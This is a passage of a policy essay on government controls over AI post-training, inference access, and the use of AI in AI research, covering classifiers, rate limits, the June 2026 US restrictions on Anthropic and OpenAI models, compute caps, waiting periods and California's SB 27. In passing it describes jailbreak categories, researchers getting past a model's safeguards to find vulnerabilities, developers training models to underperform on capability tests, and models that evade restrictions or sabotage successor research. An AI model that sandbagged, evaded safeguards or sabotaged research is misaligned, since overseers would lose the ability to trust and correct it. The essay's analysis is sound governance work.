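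By the standard formula, that attack takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about half an hour on the 16 unregistered H100s. The strongest published result therefore protects a small model against about half an hour of computation on hardware that the strictest treaty would not restrict. Still, an attacker also needs 300 million tokens of suitable text, which may be harder to get than chips, and many would-be attackers wouldn't know how to start. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

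Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. A developer can leave out a few specialised areas of biology without harming the product. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, and nobody has a way to filter out the ability to plan or deceive.

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest rating to models that can't be fine-tuned, meaning that working prototypes don't exist or important aspects remain undefined. *Deep Ignorance*, published a month later, improves the outlook for biology, but a government still can't assume that an open-weight model will stay as it was when released. Resistance to fine-tuning is worth requiring as one layer of protection, provided that nobody relaxes the rules on publication because of it.

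### Safety training and repairs

A strict ban on post-training would prevent some repairs to unsafe models, which is the obvious objection to it. The treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts only methods that change a model's weights, and it specifically excludes prompting. A developer with a closed model could therefore still change its standing instructions, filter requests and answers, add monitoring or switch the model off. Such measures can be powerful, as OpenAI found when the ordinary ChatGPT safeguards cut its prototype's break-ins more than a hundredfold. But these measures leave the model's weights unchanged, and a model that tries to get around its restrictions needs retraining.

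So a restriction needs an exemption, and the simplest would be for training whose purpose is safety. The history of the field suggests that this would exempt almost any training. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* recalls that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the scores, began as a safety project to stop chatbots from producing garbage. It ended up making chatbots good enough to sell. A company could honestly have called that work safety training. It could say the same today of training a model to admit uncertainty, follow instructions precisely or check its own work, because each makes the model both safer and more useful.

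An exemption by size is easier to check. The treaty effectively has one, since it does not restrict runs below 10^22 FLOP. For the example model, that is enough to fine-tune on about 17 billion tokens, thousands of times more than it takes to teach the model to refuse a new category of request. Most urgent repairs would fit within this limit. But so would runs that add real capability, such as s1, which used about a thousandth of the limit, and a developer could do many of these in a row.

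A government could instead judge post-training by its result. The developer would test the model before and after, and could keep the new version if safety had improved and general capability had risen by no more than a set amount. This approach is closest to what the government cares about, but the measurements are coarse. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its own index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4, while Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than its predecessor. Running the same tests on both versions removes some of the uncertainty, but a regulator could still easily miss a gain of that size. Each new version should therefore be compared with the model as it was when the restriction began, because otherwise a developer could gain two points at a time indefinitely.

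Developers might also hide an improvement by training the model to do badly on the capability tests. This would be risky for them, because many employees would know and auditors could expose it with the brief retraining that Larsen and colleagues suggest.

The treaty deals with larger runs through case-by-case approval. Its technical body can authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, but the United States or China can veto them. The treaty's examples include safety evaluations but not safety training, although the general wording could cover that too. Approval suits a planned, months-long programme of safety training but is too slow when a model is already causing harm. The veto also lets each country block fixes to the other's faulty models.

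The most workable arrangement for closed models would let developers make small repairs at once, provided they report them within a few days and submit each new version to tests against the original baseline. Larger runs would need approval in advance, with evaluators inside the company who can examine the training environments as well as the scores. A developer whose models kept exceeding the baseline would lose the right to make repairs without permission.

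No version of this works for open weights. There is nobody to apply for an exemption or to withdraw one from, and a developer who publishes a corrected model can't make people replace the old one. Someone who wants the version without safeguards will keep it, or remake it from the new one in a few minutes.

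## Restricting inference: who may run a model, for what purpose and how much

When a developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers, others can use the model only by sending the developer requests, which it can read, count or refuse. A government can therefore restrict most inference by giving orders to a few companies. It can limit who has access to a model, what the model will do for them, how much they may run it, and which machines may run it. Companies already impose many of these limits to prevent abuse and allocate their chips. In June 2026, the US government intervened directly in who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

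### Who has access

The most basic way to control access to a model is to require an account. A customer registers, pays and receives a key, which is a long password that the customer's software sends with each request. The developer can cancel the key at any time. A government can require developers to check who their customers are, as banks must, and can decide who may have an account. Barnett and colleagues use the term "structured access" for letting only a limited group use a dangerous model, and they see no technological obstacle to it.

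Anthropic divided access this way on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable to the public with its strongest safeguards to date. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a short list of customers and later to everyone. This gives defenders time to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same tool.

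These checks have gaps. The large platforms verify that a request comes from a particular account, but they often don't know who controls it. A criminal can steal a customer's key, and a foreign intelligence service can set up a company in a permitted country. A service limited to twenty vetted organisations is much harder to infiltrate than one with millions of customers, but it excludes nearly everyone with a good reason to use the model.

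### What the model will do

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and most also use classifiers. A classifier is usually a smaller AI model that scores how likely requests and answers are to be harmful, and software blocks anything above a set score. A customer who has used a fine-tuning service to train away the main model's refusals still has to get past the classifier, because it is separate from that model.

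Dangerous requests are rare, so even a good classifier blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and for Fable 5 it made this safety margin much larger than for any earlier model.

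Users also look for jailbreaks, ways of phrasing a request that get past the safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock behaviour within the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock a particular harmful task, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. It says probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks. Someone can also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts, so a developer has to keep records and search them for patterns.

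In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that four large providers filter outputs in four different ways. For example, Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers' software can call before or after using the model. A law that merely required "output filtering" would leave some of the work to customers, including those the law was meant to restrain.

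### How much anyone may run

Limits on quantity matter because a fixed model can do more with more computation. The simplest way to use extra computation is to try repeatedly. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success and a hundred give 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one worked. A hacker usually can, because a break-in either succeeds or fails, but somebody designing a pathogen can't test a hundred designs as easily.

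Two measurements from 2024 show how much more computation at inference can improve a model's results. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown and colleagues had an open-weight model attempt a set of real software repairs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each, and 56% at least once with 250 attempts each. The ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of o3 on visual puzzles, where it scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Such gains become expensive. The leading models of 2026 routinely write long chains of reasoning, so customers already get part of this benefit without asking for it.

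Copies of a model can also divide up a task and share what they learn. The most striking example is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which involved about 700 agents, though 70 might also have carried it out.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers what happens to government policy if developers increasingly get better results from inference instead of pretraining. According to Ord, the effects depend on whether developers use the extra inference compute to serve customers or to train models.

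If developers spend their compute when customers use the model, its abilities depend less on the weights and more on who can pay to run them. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* concludes that publishing or stealing weights would matter somewhat less, because somebody with the weights but few chips would have a weaker system. The first models as capable as people would have less immediate impact, since they would be expensive to run. Rules based on training compute could stop working. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts or reason at length.

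Ord finds the effects more ambiguous if the extra inference happens during training. A developer can let a model work on each problem for a long time and then train it to reach the same answers quickly. The model then no longer needs as much inference to use the ability, and anyone who steals the weights gets it too. Developers today use extra inference both in deployment and in training, so Ord's reassuring point about stolen weights is only partly right.

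Providers already count every token and limit how fast customers can use their models. In May 2026, according to Ansari's survey, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest paid tier 50 requests a minute and those on its highest numbered tier 4,000. OpenAI raised customers' limits in steps as their total payments rose from $5 to $1,000. These limits protect the companies' chips and finances, but they hardly restrict a hacker, since even Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 72,000 short requests a day.

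A usage limit low enough to stop a hundred attempts at a break-in would also block ordinary work. For the example model of 100 billion parameters, a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or about eleven minutes on three H100s running at a tenth of their theoretical rate. A more practical rule would require anyone who wanted to run thousands of agents at once to explain the agents' purpose, and would require the provider to combine usage across all of a customer's accounts. A customer could still avoid the rule by dividing the work among several providers, unless those providers shared records.

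### Where the model may run

Governments may want a model to run only in certain countries or data centres, so that they can inspect it or switch it off. Providers already offer something like this to customers who want their data to stay in a particular region. Ansari points out that the available records show where a platform sent a request, but don't prove which chips processed it.

Tying a model to particular chips could also make stolen weights useless. Some chips contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides its contents even from the computer's owner and can produce a signed statement of what software it is running. A developer could keep the weights encrypted and give the decryption key only to approved chips. Nvidia offers such protection on the H100 and B200, but none of the four providers in Ansari's survey let customers use it through their ordinary model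 services. Ansari expects adding it to take two or three years.

Barnett and colleagues also list models that can run only on specific hardware, and give this idea their lowest readiness rating. This is difficult to enforce because a model's calculations are ordinary multiplications and additions, which any sufficiently large chip can do. A thief who gets the decrypted weights can therefore run the model on other chips. The protection depends on keeping the decryption key inside the chip, even when a well-equipped laboratory has the chip and plenty of time to extract it.

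### How ready these controls are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a provider's system is doing, seven verify that the records are true, and seven enforce limits. The evidence comes from the technical literature and from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood on 22 May 2026.

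A mechanism counts as currently deployable if a major provider has the underlying technology in production. Fifteen of the twenty qualify, including token counting, account identification, output filters, rate limits and procedures for cutting off a customer. Two more need a few years of integration work, and two need perhaps five to ten years of research. One of the last two is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer, which is possible for small models but takes far too much computation for large ones. Energy monitoring for individual requests is still speculative.

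Ansari then asked whether each mechanism would work against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles. The figures below show how many mechanisms were rated adequate against two of those roles.

| | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer using somebody else's service** | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
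| **Operator running the model itself** | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A state that runs a model in its own data centres can switch off the filters, ignore the quotas and falsify the records. Against such a state, Ansari rates seventeen mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective: rate limits, protected chip environments, and digital signatures on the actions a model takes through its tools. Even the three partial ratings seem generous. The argument for rate limits is that the state would still need a commercial platform to operate at scale, but a state with enough chips wouldn't. Signatures are hard to forge, but a state that doesn't care whether outsiders believe its records can run the model without signatures.

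The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second engineer rated seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Weighted agreement was 0.74, which is usually considered substantial, but unweighted agreement was only 0.53. Nobody independently checked the ratings of how well the mechanisms resist adversaries. Ansari also searched the companies' documentation for keywords instead of reading it all, which is understandable because Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages long.

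These weaknesses affect the figure of fifteen much more than the figure of zero. It is debatable whether a half-finished product counts as deployable, and Ansari includes reports of capability tests even though outsiders have to take the company's word for them. But an operator's ability to disable controls on its own machines hardly depends on anyone's rating.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

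On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

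Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone worldwide. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose script sent Fable a greeting every minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

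The trouble had begun with a report from researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal did very little to reduce anyone's ability to hack.

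On 26 June, the department allowed Mythos 5 to return to certain trusted partners. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and both models were back on 1 July. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to the German broadcaster DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter also required the company to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet these requirements or if circumstances changed.

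Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first such request to an American AI company before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners, each of which the government had to approve (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI complied but objected to making this the normal procedure. No licence requirement compelled it to agree, but it could guess from what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier what might follow if it refused.

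#### The legal power and its limits

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States, which was unprecedented.

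Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Neither fits easily, because the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model as controlled technology and had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked this power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

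Export law restricts transfers to foreigners, so it didn't restrict most of what Anthropic did internally. The company's American staff could still run both models, including for AI research, and nothing stopped it from training a successor. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees until the letter of 26 June exempted them for Mythos 5. The voluntary framework has a similar gap, because its 30 days run up to a planned release and so never start for a model that a developer keeps for itself.

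Nationality was also a poor way to sort users, because the worry was a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The department used export controls because they were available and quick. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the controls would probably have failed, since Americans would have kept access to a model with the same flawed safeguards.

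Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. That would be better than another surprise letter, provided that the process includes an emergency power for cases where waiting weeks for an order would be too slow, such as when a model is already helping people hack into hospitals.

#### What became of the voluntary framework

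The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the arrangement “a licensing system in disguise”. The left-leaning Center for American Progress likewise says, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that it is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments.

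Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, since developers could more easily prepare for a published test, but there is less reason to keep the rules secret. When the rules are secret, developers can't plan for a restriction because they don't know what would trigger it, and the public can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of US export controls told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the June order, and that none had needed to.

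### What lawful users lose

Anthropic says it had to recall a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to an older model, so the loss was bearable, but security teams lost their best tool. In a limited release, developers deliberately withhold the model from some defenders. A hospital that isn't among the first 20 partners faces the same hackers as a bank that is, but has to defend itself without the model.

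Such lists also make access more unequal than price alone does. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Chatbots were like that for a while, but Ord thinks this ended when OpenAI introduced a tier costing ten times as much. Under government approval, customers need to be on good terms with officials as well as have the money, and people in other countries have no vote on who those officials are.

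Monitoring reduces users' privacy. According to Ansari's survey, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 90. Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for Fable. People ask chatbots about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, and companies paste in confidential documents. Ansari compares a duty to monitor individual requests to surveillance of communications, and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy law would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

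Governments can reduce this drawback without giving up monitoring. Classifiers can do most of the screening, and the law can limit them to detecting a few grave dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. The company can keep the records unless a court orders it to hand them over. A government that used the same system to look for tax evasion or political dissent would soon drive users to models that nobody monitors.

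### Beyond the developer's servers

Open-weight models are easy to find, and someone who downloads one needs no account, faces no classifier and can make as many attempts as the available chips allow. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

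Running a model can also take less hardware than the three H100s that the example model needs at two bytes per parameter. Many people store each weight in four bits (half a byte) instead, with little loss of quality. The example model then takes up 50 gigabytes and fits on one H100. OpenAI designed the smaller of its two gpt-oss models, with about 21 billion parameters, to run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The largest open models still need more than a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2, published in 2025, has a trillion parameters and needs about 500 gigabytes even at four bits, so it takes about eight H100s, which a small company can rent by the hour.

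How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A few months earlier, it had estimated that a top gaming card could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months before. For late 2026, the closest guide is Amodei's statement that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which publish the strongest open models. Restricting access to a closed model therefore probably gains a government between a few months and a year before anyone with a small server can run something similar.

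That is long enough to be useful if defenders use the time to fix their software. But it is a weak argument for keeping a closed model from the public for years, since by then the restriction would affect only people who obey it.

Limits on the quantity of inference can still work to some extent despite this gap. If a dangerous task takes thousands of copies working for weeks, a person with one gaming card can't do it, and anyone who rents that many chips is visible to the company that rents them out. Governments could require those companies to identify their large customers. Networks such as Petals, which splits a model across volunteers' computers, could get around this, but they are slow because generating each token requires sending data between machines over the internet.

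An American law against publishing dangerous weights would face constitutional challenges. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends including speech protections in regulation whether or not they do.

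A state that steals the weights of Mythos 5 gets the model immediately, without its classifiers, and can run as many copies as its own data centres can support.

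## Restricting the use of AI models in AI research

The US orders of June 2026 did not stop most of Anthropic's staff from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for research on successor models. Each model this research produces can then help build the next one.

This loop weakens limits on training. If AI doubled the pace at which methods improve, a fixed compute cap that had been loosening sixfold a year would loosen 36-fold a year. A model that works on its successor's training could also sabotage the research or pass on its own goals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) want to delay the point at which models are capable of this. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is behind the AI 2027 scenario and has produced many of the proposals for restricting the use of inference for AI research.

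### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

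The result depends a good deal on choices made in the analysis. Other choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and an otherwise unchanged rate.

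METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

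Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% is too high. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so Anthropic had good reason to give them more chips for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a simple model:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

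If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Capabilities grow through better methods and through more training compute. If methods contribute growth at a rate s and compute at a rate c, and compute keeps growing as before, then doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of:

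(2(s + c) − c) / s = 2 + c/s

To double the pace of AI progress without faster growth in computing power, methods must improve 3 times as fast if methods and computing power contribute equally, and 2.5 times as fast if methods contribute twice as much. Better methods require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, a two- to threefold speed-up in methods takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

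By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, 2026).

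An index is better evidence than an interview remark, and "a major factor" is vague. The two companies may also be at different points. IFP, a Washington think tank, adds that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. On balance, AI has probably sped up research noticeably at Anthropic, perhaps by less than a factor of two, and the speed-up at Google was probably smaller or later.

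Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it “may imminently meet” the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. So if a law took effect only once research had doubled in speed, people would first argue over whether that had happened, even with evaluators inside the company.

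### Waiting periods

Under a waiting period, a developer may test and sell a new model but must keep using older models for AI research until the period ends. Anthropic has adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei, as quoted by Lifland, proposes a law that would set the period at 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend it substantially. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues suggested about nine months.

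The rule delays when each improvement can start contributing to further improvements. While people still do most of the research, the developer loses little by working with a slightly older model. Once AI does nearly all of it, every generation of models has to wait before it can work on the next. The wait gives evaluators time to examine the model before it works on the code that will train its successor. If the developer releases the model during the wait, the public gets it before the developer's own AI researchers do, which reverses the usual order.

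A variant known as a freeze bans the use of any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. It is stricter than a waiting period because a model above the level never becomes eligible. But officials have to measure capability to enforce a freeze, whereas a waiting period requires only a date.

In Lifland's modelling, if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians of very wide distributions,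 from a model whose makers expect full automation soon.

The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume that the waiting period applies to every small improvement. Amodei's suggested legal wording covers only a model with “significantly greater capabilities”, so a developer could upgrade its research models in steps too small to trigger the waiting period. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

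### Research compute caps and customer minimums

A research compute cap limits the share of its compute that a developer may spend on making AI more capable, whichever model does the work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary developer that spends 66% of its compute on capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Under a 20% cap, the share for serving customers would rise to 51%, and the shares for safeguard classifiers and for research that doesn't add capability would each rise from 4% to 11%. The remaining 7% is idle in both cases.

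Tadepalli's formula shows roughly how much such a cap slows research. Suppose the developer has to cut its research compute from 66% to 15% of the total. If people do all the research, the cut affects only their experiments, and progress in methods falls to:

(15/66)^0.45 ≈ 0.51

That is about half the previous speed. If AI does all the research, the researchers also run on the capped chips. Both inputs then shrink in proportion, and progress falls to 15/66, or 23%, of its previous speed. The effect today would be between these two figures. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

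A customer minimum sets the same limit by requiring developers to use a certain share of their compute to serve the public. Lifland and colleagues would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety work, leaving 5% for capabilities. They assume that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the effect is about the same as a 10% cap. They suggest a 100% customer minimum, which would amount to a temporary pause, as a stopgap because it needs little preparation.

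The change would be large for Anthropic, which would have to more than double the share of its computing bill that goes to serving customers, from less than a third in the first half of 2026. But it would earn money from the reallocated chips, and users would get more of the service they already pay for. Under a plain cap, a developer could instead leave chips idle, where they would be useful only as a reserve for when the cap ends.

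Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to judge whether a project is really about safety. A company that used its safety allocation to improve capabilities would pay for all of the research and share the results with its competitors. But the company may keep its production code and best methods out of published experiments, so the findings may not apply to the models that matter. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be harmless if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

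### Before and after research is automated

A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has little effect until AI contributes a great deal to research, and a much larger effect after that. Suppose AI does all the research at one company and each generation of models makes research twice as fast, so that successive generations take 8 months, 4 months, 2 months and so on. The table compares a cap that cuts research to a quarter of its speed with two waiting periods, which add their length to the time each generation takes.

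| Generation | No limit | Cap | 90-day wait | Nine-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 8 months | 32 | 11 | 17 |
| **Second** | 4 | 16 | 7 | 13 |
| **Third** | 2 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| **Fourth** | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| **Fifth** | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| **Total** | 15.5 | 62 | 30.5 | 60.5 |

The cap and the nine-month wait gain almost the same total time. But the wait gains nine months in each generation, while more than half of the cap's gain comes in the first generation and only six weeks in the fifth. These invented numbers somewhat overstate the benefit of the waiting periods, because in practice older models would continue doing research during the wait.

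A delay is worth more if it comes late, because better models can help with safety research and the strongest models may be the most dangerous. An early delay is more certain, because the government may drop the rule before later generations arrive, or somebody may find a way around it.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues advised governments to choose either compute minimums or a waiting period. By November, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a post from the same group, rated caps as similar to or slightly better than lags, but recommended combining them if politics allowed. Combining them seems right, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

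| Proposal | Limit | What a developer could still use for capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's own commitment** | 14-day waiting period | Any compute, with models at least two weeks old |
| **Amodei's proposal for a law** | 60 to 90 days at first | Any compute, with models at least two or three months old |
| **AI Futures Project: waiting period** | About nine months | Any compute, with models at least nine months old |
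| **AI Futures Project: minimums** | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety work | The newest models, on 5% of compute |
| **Dean and Larsen's modelled cap** | 15% | The newest models, on 15% of compute |

### What counts as capabilities research

Companies will dispute which of their work a cap covers. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition of "capabilities activities". First, cutting the compute spent on these activities must slow AI progress substantially, even after companies relabel whatever they can. Second, reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify an activity, though they needn't agree on how useful it is. Third, a company may count an activity as safety or product work only if its purpose is narrow. Westover and Sheffield would drop the exclusions for safety and product work if they proved too difficult to judge.

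The difficult cases are ordinary parts of a developer's day:

- **Customer conversations.** Serving customers is normally outside the cap, but a developer can later train on the transcripts. Dean and Larsen count that portion as capabilities, 2% of all compute in their example.
- **Coding agents.** An engineer may use an agent to fix the billing system in the morning and to speed up the training code in the afternoon. The agent's activity looks similar on the chips, so classification depends on what the code is for.
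- **Tests.** A developer needs tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is safe to release. It can use the same tests to choose between two training methods, which is capabilities research.
- **Training that makes a model both safer and more useful.** Dean and Larsen count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than too little. That is reasonable for a cap, since a regulator can raise the percentage to make up for anything wrongly included. But it is harder on a small safety team whose project is counted, because the team then has to compete for the capped compute with colleagues building the next product.

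They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which works for a cap but not for a waiting period. Suppose a researcher asks the newest model for a better way to train and gets a 10,000-token answer. With the example model of 100 billion parameters, the answer takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, or about five seconds on one H100. This would use a negligible part of a cap, but the answer could be the most valuable thing the company learns that month. Auditors enforcing a waiting period therefore have to look at what people ask the model to do. Lifland and colleagues think this is feasible with some trial and error. They would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would give these up if companies abused them.

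### California's SB 27

On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which contains a cap and a waiting period that would both begin on 1 April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) strongly support the bill but list its weaknesses in some detail. They have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors.

The bill would apply to a "very large frontier developer", one that has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier AI research in the past 12 months. The cap would limit the percentage of the developer's compute used for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The waiting period would start at the last change to a model's weights. During this period, the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve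 it to customers or run it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its outputs to materially improve frontier architectures or training processes.

The bill leaves both the percentage cap and the length of the waiting period blank. A 60% cap and a 14-day wait would change little, while a 15% cap and a nine-month wait would make it one of the strictest AI laws anywhere. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

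Starting the waiting period at the last change to the weights stops a developer from training a model continuously and claiming that training finished months ago. But if a developer corrects a fault by retraining a model that its researchers already use, the corrected version has to wait while the faulty one remains eligible. Legislators could fix this by exempting small repairs from the wait, subject to the before-and-after tests discussed for post-training.

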